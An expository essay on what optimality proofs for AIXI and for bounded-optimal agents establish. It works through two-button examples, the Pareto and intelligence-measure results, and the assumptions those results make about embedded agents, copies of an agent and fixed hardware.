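# What optimality proofs for ideal agents do and do not say about agents inside the world

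## Ideal agents, agents inside the world, and what an optimality proof states

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a mathematical description of a decision-maker whose choices are the best possible by some exact standard. The best-known example is AIXI, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more probability to the simpler ones, and takes all of them into account when planning its actions. No computer can run AIXI. Another line of work starts with a particular machine and looks for the program that scores best among all those the machine can run. An agent running that program is called bounded-optimal.

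Theorists have proved optimality results for both kinds of agent, and researchers still use these results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, takes AIXI as the formal upper limit of machine intelligence and uses it to bound what systems far beyond human ability could do. But the proofs concern an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. A real AI system runs on hardware inside that world, where people and other programs can inspect it, copy it or switch it off. How far the theorems apply to such a system depends on exactly what they state, and they start from a model of how an agent and a world interact.

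### The interaction model

At each discrete time step, the agent picks an *action* from a finite list, and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* consists of all the actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor, or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal, supplies the reward.

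A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, sometimes chosen at random, for every possible history. The *environment* gives the probability of each percept for every history and next action. Most practical work on learning from reward assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision. The theory of ideal agents instead lets the environment depend on the whole past, so the agent may never see the same situation twice, and a mistake at the third step may still reduce its reward at the three-millionth.

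Comparing policies requires a single score. Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so theorists usually count later rewards for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the next reward and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when the policy meets the environment from that point on. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as a reward now. Some versions of the theory instead give the agent a fixed lifetime and add up its rewards without discounting. Under either scheme every environment has at least one optimal policy, and an agent that knew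 its environment would face only the problem of computing it.

### The universal prior and AIXI

The agent does not know its environment. A Bayesian agent therefore starts with a *hypothesis class*, a set of candidate environments, and a *prior*, which gives each candidate some probability. After every percept, it shifts probability toward the candidates that predicted the percept well. The average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, is itself an environment, called the mixture. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest value in the mixture.

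A classic theorem, restated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), justifies learning in this way. If the prior gives some weight to the true environment, a condition called the *grain of truth*, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent experiences. The environment does not have to be stable or repetitive. The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions about the results of actions that the agent never takes.

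AIXI's hypothesis class contains roughly all the environments that a program could generate, including random ones. (The exact condition is lower semicomputability, which the next part explains.) Leike considers such classes large enough to include the physical universe, because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The *universal prior* gives environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a chosen reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of reference computer.

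AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this class and this prior. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the reference computer, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that output the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The steps before $k$ have already happened, so a program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. To the left of the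 bracket, each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" stands for the agent's best action in response. The "arg max" at the far left picks the action that has the highest expected total reward.

For each action available now, AIXI calculates the average total reward across all environments that fit the past, giving simpler environments more weight and assuming perfect play afterward. It then takes the action with the highest average. The planning alone is infeasible in practice, since looking twenty steps ahead with just two actions and two percepts already involves about a trillion possible futures. The sum over programs is worse, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the required output.

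### Why AIXI lies outside the class it considers

A function is *computable* if a program can work out its value to any desired precision and then stop. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach the value from below, with estimates that never fall but don't show how far they are from the value. It is *limit-computable* if a program's guesses, which may move up or down, eventually settle on the value without a signal that they have. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare a limit-computing program to an "anytime algorithm" because a user can stop it at any moment and take the current guess, which will be close if the program has run long enough.

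AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable because a program can run all candidate programs in parallel and add each one's weight to the total when it produces the right percepts. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI itself is harder to compute than its mixture.

No program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. A programmer could then build an environment that runs this program internally, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some prior probability $w$ greater than zero. There, AIXI receives only zero rewards. Because it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, the value it expects from that policy approaches zero and eventually drops below $w$. The probability AIXI assigns to the environment has not fallen, because every percept has been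 consistent with it, so AIXI expects a deviation to be worth at least $w$. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

The argument extends to lower semicomputability. If a program could eventually confirm the right action from a finite list, a user could wait for the confirmation, and the policy would be computable after all. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not lower semicomputable, and as Meulemans and colleagues point out, it falls outside the first AIXI's hypothesis class. The first AIXI then lacks a grain of truth, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. Leike's argument that such classes are broad rests on known physics, which does not allow for an AIXI.

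For some reference computers, AIXI with Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition of value is not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter get a limit-computable version by changing how the definition treats environments that might end and accepting actions whose value is within a small margin of the best. They regard limit-computability as a minimum requirement for any ideal meant to guide practical research.

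### Two buttons

An agent choosing between two buttons illustrates what kind of result an optimality proof establishes. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either always gives 1, with prior probability 0.2, or always gives 0, with prior probability 0.8. The agent has $m$ rounds and wants to maximize its expected total reward.

Always pressing A earns $0.5m$. The alternative is to press B once and then stay with the better button. With probability 0.2 the agent finds that B pays and earns $m$ in total. With probability 0.8 it loses one round and earns $0.5(m-1)$. The expected total is

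$$0.2m + 0.8\times 0.5(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

which exceeds $0.5m$ only if $m$ is greater than 4. Over three rounds the agent should leave B alone (1.5 against 1.4), and over ten it should try B (5.6 against 5). If B is worth trying at all, it is worth trying in the first round, since each round of delay costs 0.1 on average.

"Try B first" is thus the optimal policy for ten rounds, but four times in five the agent that follows it ends with 4.5 instead of the 5 it would have got by never trying B. This claim of optimality has the same four parts as AIXI's.

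| Part of the claim | Two buttons | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Best among these policies | Every rule for choosing A or B after any run of payouts | Every policy, computable or not |
| Over this class | Two possible machines | All lower semicomputable environments |
| Under this prior | 0.2 and 0.8 | More weight for shorter programs |
| Through this interface | Button presses and payouts | Actions and percepts |

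Changing any part, such as the prior, can change the answer. If the agent's prior probability that B gives reward is $p$, trying B is worthwhile only when $m$ exceeds $1/p - 1$. At $p = 0.01$ that means more than 99 rounds. An agent with that prior and fifty rounds never presses B, earns 25, and never learns whether it could have earned 50, but it is still Bayes-optimal. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AIXI, which explores only where it expects the information to increase its reward. AIXI's optimality means that no other agent has a higher expected reward under its prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

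The class of candidate machines can also leave out the real one. If B pays 0 on the first press and 1 on every later press, the real machine matches neither of the two candidates. The agent tries B, sees 0, and never presses it again. The proof remains correct because it concerns an average over only the two candidates.

The interface also matters because the calculation above is right for a machine that responds only to presses, but wrong for one that reads the agent's program. Suppose the machine holds a copy of that program and makes B pay only if the program would never press B. The calculation used the same 0.2 for both policies, but whether B pays now depends on the agent's policy. Over ten rounds, trying B earns 4.5 for certain, while ignoring it earns 5.

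Some guarantees do not average over the prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses *asymptotic optimality*, which requires that, in every environment of the class, the agent eventually acts as well as possible from its current situation, or within a small margin of that. With the two original machines and an unlimited number of rounds, trying B once meets this standard whichever machine is real, and always pressing A does not. The standard compares the agent with the best it can still achieve, so losses it can no longer undo do not count against it. The class and the interface remain unchanged.

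### A robot in the room it acts on

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. AIXI receives percepts and chooses actions much as a person playing a video game sees a screen and presses buttons, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. The *Cartesian boundary* is the assumption that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this assumption accurate for an algorithm that plays chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world.

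If the computer that runs Leike's robot stands in the room where the robot works, the robot's arm could reach the computer's power cable. A visitor could read the memory, edit the program or put a second robot with the same program in the next room. None of these events is an action or a percept in the model. The robot is an *embedded agent*: a physical part of the environment it acts on, so the environment can read, change or destroy it. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

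Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this description in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their world is a computation in which every cell updates by the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that can imitate any computer. The agent is a finite patch of cells that hold its inputs, internal state and outputs, and the world's rule carries out the agent's computation. The world always has more capacity than any agent within it. They also prove that if only the input cells can influence the agent's internal state over some number of steps, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with partial information, as in the old model. On this account, the boundary is a condition that a physical system may or may not satisfy. The robot's computer satisfies it while the camera feed is the only thing that affects its memory, but no longer does if spilled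 coffee gets into the case and alters that memory.

The dispute over what the optimality proofs are worth concerns three assumptions: a boundary between agent and world, the absence of matching opponents, and fixed resources. The boundary assumption fails for the robot whenever something other than a percept alters its program, or something other than its actions, such as the contents of its memory, influences what others do.

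The absence of matching opponents means that nothing in the environment can do what the agent does or work out in advance what it will do. For AIXI this follows from the hypothesis class, since no environment in the class can contain another AIXI. Actual AI systems have no such guarantee, and Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying of both memory and code among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. Meulemans and colleagues also note that several AI systems may be instances of one base model. Demski and Garrabrant connect this assumption with the boundary between agent and environment. They point out that a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and it is then unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

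Each theory fixes the agent's computing resources in a different way. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can gain nothing from more. The bounded-optimal agent has one machine, and its optimality proof compares only the programs that machine can run. Genewein and colleagues observe that an AI system could move to a faster computer, possibly while it is running. The best program for its current machine may not be the best for the next one, and a proof that holds the machine constant cannot establish whether switching would be better.

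## The case for the universal agent as the upper limit of intelligence

Hutter and Shane Legg offer AIXI as a description of perfect performance. They think a theory of intelligence should first establish the best possible behavior and then ask how close a real machine can come to it. Legg and Hutter (2007) defend this order in *Universal Intelligence* by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that theorists should define a concept in its strongest form and accept that every practical test for it has limits.

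Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show how to build a combustion engine. But thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for every heat engine, including engines not yet invented. If AIXI sets a similar limit for intelligence, that limit has to come from the theorems about AIXI.

### Few errors in prediction

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The theory involves no actions or rewards. Its predictor weights and eliminates programs as AIXI does, then chooses as the next symbol of a sequence the one predicted by the programs with the most total weight.

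Leike gives a short argument that if a $K$-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most $K$ errors, however long the sequence continues. The programs' weights initially sum to at most 1. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong symbol had at least as much weight as those that predicted the right one, so the correct programs held at most half of the total. Each error therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight, and after $n$ errors at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The program that generates the sequence is never wrong, so it keeps its weight of $2^{-K}$, and $n$ cannot exceed $K$.

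Random sequences force errors on everyone, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If the informed predictor makes $E$ errors on average, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities, Leike's bound on the expected number of extra errors is

$$K\ln 4+\sqrt{2EK\ln 16}$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ and a million unavoidable errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 76,000 more errors, or 7.6 percent. With ten billion unavoidable errors, the excess is at most 0.07 percent. For sequences of zeros and ones whose true probabilities always differ from even odds by at least some fixed amount, the total excess is finite.

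No general method can compute $K$, so a user could not work out the best bound for a given sequence. The predictor's confidence in the right symbol may also approach certainty more slowly than any computable function. But the bound holds separately for each computable source of data, and a different reference computer changes it only by adding a constant to $K$.

### Accurate expectations about its own actions

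When the learner also acts, the guarantee covers the consequences of its actions. Leike proves that if a Bayesian agent's prior has a grain of truth, its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. This follows from accurate prediction. A policy's value is an average of quantities between 0 and 1, so if the mixture and the true environment give nearly the same probabilities to every possible future under that policy, its value is nearly the same in both.

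The result holds for any policy, including a bad one. In the two-button example, an agent that always presses A correctly expects 0.5 per round and learns nothing about B.

### No rival that is better everywhere

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. If such a policy existed, its average performance, weighted by the prior, would be higher than that of the Bayes-optimal policy, because the prior gives every environment in the class some positive weight. But the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average by definition, so no such policy can exist.

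Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. A more demanding condition also rules out rivals that gain a lot in many environments at a small cost in a few. Let $w_\nu$ be the prior probability of environment $\nu$, $\pi^*$ the Bayes-optimal policy and $\pi$ any other policy. *Balanced Pareto optimality* means that

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^{\pi^*}-V_\nu^{\pi}\right)\ \ge\ 0$$

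so a rival's weighted gains never exceed its weighted losses. With two buttons and ten rounds, the Bayes-optimal policy tries B first. A rival that always presses A gains 0.5 if B is worthless, which has probability 0.8, and loses 5 if B pays, which has probability 0.2. Its weighted gain is 0.4 and its weighted loss is 1.

By this inequality, if a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. Under the universal prior, an environment with a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 30-bit program. A rival that loses 0.0005 in the simpler environment may therefore gain as much as 0.5 in the more complex one, while a rival that loses 0.5 in the more complex environment can gain at most 0.0005 in the simpler one. Balanced Pareto optimality thus guarantees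 much more about AIXI's performance in simple environments than in complex ones.

### Convergence to the best behavior, where some policy can achieve it

Neither form of Pareto optimality requires the agent ever to become good at anything in particular. Hutter's other main theorem concerns policies that eventually perform well. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows. He proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too.

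The proof compares policies by their shortfall, which is how far a policy's average reward lies below the best possible. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest shortfall of any policy when averaged over the prior. So if another policy's shortfall goes to zero in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy's prior-weighted average shortfall must also go to zero. That average includes the policy's shortfall in the true environment multiplied by the environment's prior weight $w$, so the shortfall there is at most the average divided by $w$. Since $w$ is fixed, that shortfall also goes to zero.

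Hutter applies the theorem to *Markov decision processes*, environments in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The processes in Hutter's class are *ergodic*, which means that some policy visits every state repeatedly, so the agent can recover from any early mistake. A crude policy succeeds in all of them. It acts at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ steps of a lifetime of $m$ steps (about ten thousand in a million), estimates how the environment works, and follows the best plan for that estimate. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, so a lifetime a thousand times longer reduces it tenfold. In a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy converges at least this fast without being programmed to explore. With discounted rewards, the theorem for ergodic processes requires an agent that looks further ahead as it ages, which excludes the usual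 constant discount factor.

Legg and Hutter overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Leike points out that the guarantee for ergodic processes requires an agent whose prior covers only such processes, and AIXI's prior covers far more. In one computable environment, pressing the left button first leads to reward 0 forever, and pressing the right button first leads to reward 1 forever. In another, the effects are reversed. No policy makes the right first press in both. AIXI's hypothesis class contains both environments, so no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class. Whether AIXI does well even in an ergodic environment therefore depends on its prior.

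### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that could apply to any machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave each part of the phrase a mathematical form.

Goals become rewards, because an examiner cannot assume that a machine understands instructions and has to guide it as a trainer guides an animal. The range of environments becomes every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. With that limit the measure needs no discount factor, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid because for any fixed planning horizon some task needs a longer one. Since the environments are infinite in number, the measure cannot weight them all equally, and it uses the weights of the universal prior.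 The *Legg-Hutter score* of policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where the sum covers all these environments and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment $\mu$.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, any agent does perfectly in a complex environment that gives full reward for every action.

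The measure rewards good judgment over luck. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one by one. The player receives each note only by answering "yes". After twelve rounds an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in round thirteen. A player too dull to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

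Legg and Hutter's measure rewards breadth more than excellence at one task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. They do not know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since the human brain is specialized for information from human senses.

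AIXI gets the highest Legg-Hutter score by construction, provided that the score and AIXI use the same class of environments and the same weights. The score is the weighted sum of a policy's values across all environments, which is the policy's value in the mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in the mixture. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. Leike proves that maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence and balanced Pareto optimality are the same property, so the score adds no independent evidence that AIXI is the ideal. Legg and Hutter's case depends on whether their verbal definition captures intelligence and whether each step from that definition to the formula is reasonable.

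The choice of weights is the most disputed step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the informal definition as similar to many others that relate intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. The objection matters because someone who accepts the informal definition but chooses different weights gets a different measure and, in general, a different best agent.

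Leike shows that, for a version of the measure with discounting, computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. A policy can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table and do anything afterward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a table for a thousand steps, the policy loses at most about 0.00004 of the score. But even with only two possible percepts, the table needs about $10^{301}$ entries, and no program can compute them in general.

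### The endpoint of a scale

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, use the score to structure a forecast of how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They define *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, as a system about as capable as the median human at most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence, or *ASI*, outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the endpoint of the scale, and increasingly powerful systems can approach it but never reach it.

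They think AI progress could continue well beyond human level and might accelerate, although they stress how uncertain any forecast is. They estimate that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, a figure that multiplies together the gains from better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. They leave open how much obstacles such as a shortage of training data will slow progress along these routes.

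The theory of AIXI supports this position in a limited way. Extrapolating from current trends may mislead if future systems differ greatly from present ones, and AIXI offers another view of superintelligence, starting from its theoretical upper limit. The Legg-Hutter score extends far beyond the human level, so the theory gives no reason to think that progress must stop there. Genewein and colleagues also draw on arguments that pretraining approximates universal prediction, but they do not use the score literally and consider their theoretical arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

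Proponents of AIXI as the upper limit concede several shortcomings. Neither AIXI nor the intelligence score is computable. Algorithms that approximate AIXI exist, but the computing power that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each equal step in intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI also lies outside its own hypothesis class, a problem that Meulemans and colleagues address with an embedded extension. Critics may also object that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in this one. Genewein and colleagues reply that theorists could either restrict the class to tasks of human interest, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees if done strictly, or keep every task and change the weights.

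### From all computable worlds to this one

The objection about averages also affects the comparison with thermodynamics, because the thermodynamic limit holds for each engine, while AIXI's limit holds for a weighted average over worlds. Whether AIXI's limit restricts what a system can do in this world depends on how much weight the average gives this world.

Suppose that this world is a computable environment with prior weight $w$. By the balanced Pareto inequality, a rival's advantage over AIXI here, multiplied by $w$, cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. The other environments have a total weight of at most $1-w$, and no loss is larger than 1, so the advantage is at most

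$$\frac{1-w}{w}$$

Values lie between 0 and 1, so no advantage can be larger than 1, and the limit restricts the advantage only if $w$ is more than one half. If the shortest program for this world had just 100 bits, $w$ would be about $10^{-30}$ and the limit about $10^{30}$. AIXI's maximal score would then not restrict a rival's advantage in this world. Hutter likewise notes that a policy based on a better estimate of the true environment outperforms the Bayes-optimal policy there, though it probably does worse in other environments.

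Genewein and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair test would compare a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data. Hutter's theorems hold after any history, with updated probabilities in place of the prior. If the data raise the probability of the true world to 0.99, a rival's advantage is at most about 0.01. But data do not always have this effect. If two environments agree on everything the agent has seen and differ only about actions it has never tried, their relative weights stay the same for as long as it avoids those actions. This is the case for the agent that never tries button B, and in a world where B gives a reward, a rival that presses it gets twice as much reward. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialized system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and expect AIXI to win only when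 the set is broad enough.

In each world, the bound on prediction errors limits how many errors Solomonoff induction makes, but a competitor can still make fewer. A predictor with the right program built in makes none on the sequence it was built for. Similarly, AIXI's expected reward in this world cannot exceed that of the best policy for this world and may be much lower. AIXI's optimality theorems do not establish how large the difference is.

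AIXI therefore sets an upper limit on general ability as measured by the Legg-Hutter score. A person whose uncertainty about the world exactly matched the universal prior would also judge AIXI the best choice for this world. But people who build AI systems know much more about physics, language and the tasks they care about than the universal prior contains, and they can build this knowledge into their systems.

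Most of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list for a real superintelligence hold in this world under any prior. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, experiments on living things take time, and some problems require more computation than any physical machine could perform. Genewein and colleagues caution that even given these limits, it is not easy to tell whether a particular feat, such as "curing" aging, is possible.

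## The case for the best program on a given machine

AIXI's optimality proof compares policies without counting the computation they require. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue that agents cannot meet the classical standard of rationality because of the computation it requires. They propose that theorists rank the programs an agent's machine can run instead of the actions the agent could take.

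### A standard no program can meet

A perfectly rational agent takes the best available action at every moment, given what it has observed. Computing that action takes time, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer playing chess under tournament rules. A programmer could write a program that finds the optimal move by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time.

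The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that, for each decision, an agent should choose the sequence of computations that gives the best result after accounting for the time and computing resources they use. But choosing that sequence is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem. Rough versions of the idea help in practice, for example to limit how far a chess program looks ahead, but the exact version is as unattainable as perfect rationality.

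Russell (2017) concludes in *Defining Intelligence* that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. If an agent cannot calculate what it should do, it cannot follow a rule that requires the result of that calculation. A designer can still ask which program will do best on average over the decisions the agent will face. The designer controls the program, which produces both the agent's thinking and its actions.

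### From a program to a policy

Russell and Subramanian treat a machine $M$ as a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program $l$, the program's internal state $I_t$ and the latest percept $O_t$, and returns a new internal state and an action:

$$(I_{t+1},A_t)=M(l,I_t,O_t)$$

The machine can execute only a limited number of instructions per step. If the program is still working when a step ends, the action may be to do nothing. Running the program on every possible sequence of percepts gives a complete policy, which Russell and Subramanian call the *agent function* and write as $\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)$. The same program has a different agent function on a faster machine because its answers arrive earlier.

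An agent function is *feasible* for $M$ if some program produces it on $M$. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, because the program must give the right answer on time, not just eventually.

The designer supplies a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, a probability for each of them, and a utility function that scores whole histories of the environment. The program itself need not contain the utility function or any representation of a goal. If $V(f,\mathbf{E})$ is the average utility of agent function $f$, the *bounded-optimal* program is

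$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),\mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program that $M$ can run. Perfect rationality maximizes the same $V$ over all agent functions, feasible or not.

A best program always exists because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. A memory of eight megabytes holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. At least one of those programs has the highest expected score at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

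Bounded optimality thus changes the set of policies being compared. Like AIXI's optimality, it depends on a class of environments and a prior, though the designer now chooses both. It also keeps the Cartesian boundary and treats the machine $M$ as fixed.

### Two programs and two machines

Suppose a machine can run either of two programs. The quick one takes 1 second and returns an action of quality 0.6. The slow one takes 3 seconds and returns an action of quality 0.9. Each second of delay lowers the score by 0.1.

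| | Quick program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | $0.6-0.1=0.5$ | $0.9-0.3=0.6$ |
| Machine half as fast | $0.6-0.2=0.4$ | $0.9-0.6=0.3$ |

The slow program is bounded-optimal on the original machine, and the quick program is bounded-optimal on the machine half as fast. The quick program becomes the better one when the speed drops below two thirds of the original. Under a standard that ignored computing time, an optimal program would have to deliver quality 0.9 with no delay on both machines, which neither program can do.

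### Deadlines and the mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian prove bounded optimality for a simple kind of machine. Its programs are sequences of ready-made decision rules, each with a known running time and a known quality. The machine runs the rules in order until time is up or the sequence ends, then takes the action recommended by the best rule it has completed. The task consists of separate episodes, so a decision in one has no effect on the next.

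If the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If delay has a fixed cost per second, as in the two-program example, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting that cost. An unpredictable deadline makes it worthwhile to combine rules. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, a signal announces its arrival, and an episode without an answer scores zero. The quick program alone then scores $0.9\times0.6=0.54$ on average, and the slow one alone $0.7\times0.9=0.63$. Running the quick program first and then the slow one scores

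$$0.3\times0.6+0.6\times0.9=0.72$$

because the machine has the quick answer to fall back on if the deadline falls between the first and fourth seconds.

With many rules, trying every sequence would take too long. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence runs its rules in order of increasing quality and ends with the best one. Their algorithm fills in a table with the best value achievable for each final rule and finishing time, extending shorter sequences one rule at a time. With forty rules that take 1 to 40 seconds, filling in the table takes on the order of a million steps, while there are about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality.

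A simulated mail sorter illustrates the method. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and the machine reads the postal code on each one and sends it to a bin before the next arrives. A correct bin scores 1 and a wrong bin 0, and the machine can also send a letter to a reject bin for a fixed score. The rules are forty neural networks whose accuracy rises with running time, from about 59 percent at one second to 93 percent at three. An existing sorter used a single network. In the simulation, the best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters per minute, where the sequence scored about 7 percent higher on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

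The proof covers only a narrow class of programs. The sequence is the best arrangement of the rules supplied, but a better-designed network or a different kind of program might outperform it. Russell and Subramanian relax one assumption by letting a separate algorithm learn the rules and estimate their quality. If each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program loses at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. For example, if $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\epsilon_q=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.04. These error bounds hold with high probability, provided that future episodes resemble those used for learning.

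### What a constant-factor speed-up buys

A change in hardware can make a bounded-optimal program second best, as the two-program example demonstrates. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare algorithms by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian allow the same slack in *asymptotic bounded optimality*. In its simplest form, a program $l$ has this property on machine $M$ if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every rival program $l'$,

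$$V(l,kM,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V(l',M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. The version they use for most results compares worst-case scores and considers only environments above some level of complexity. They speed up the machine because simply letting the program run longer would not be equivalent when delay has a cost and the program controls its own running time.

On the half-speed machine, the slow program scores 0.3 and the quick one 0.4. A speed-up of 1.2 cuts the slow program's running time from six seconds to five and raises its score to 0.4, so it needs only better hardware to match the quick one. The slow program therefore satisfies the relaxed definition on both machines. The quick program fails it on the original machine, because no speed-up can raise its score to the 0.6 that the slow one earns there.

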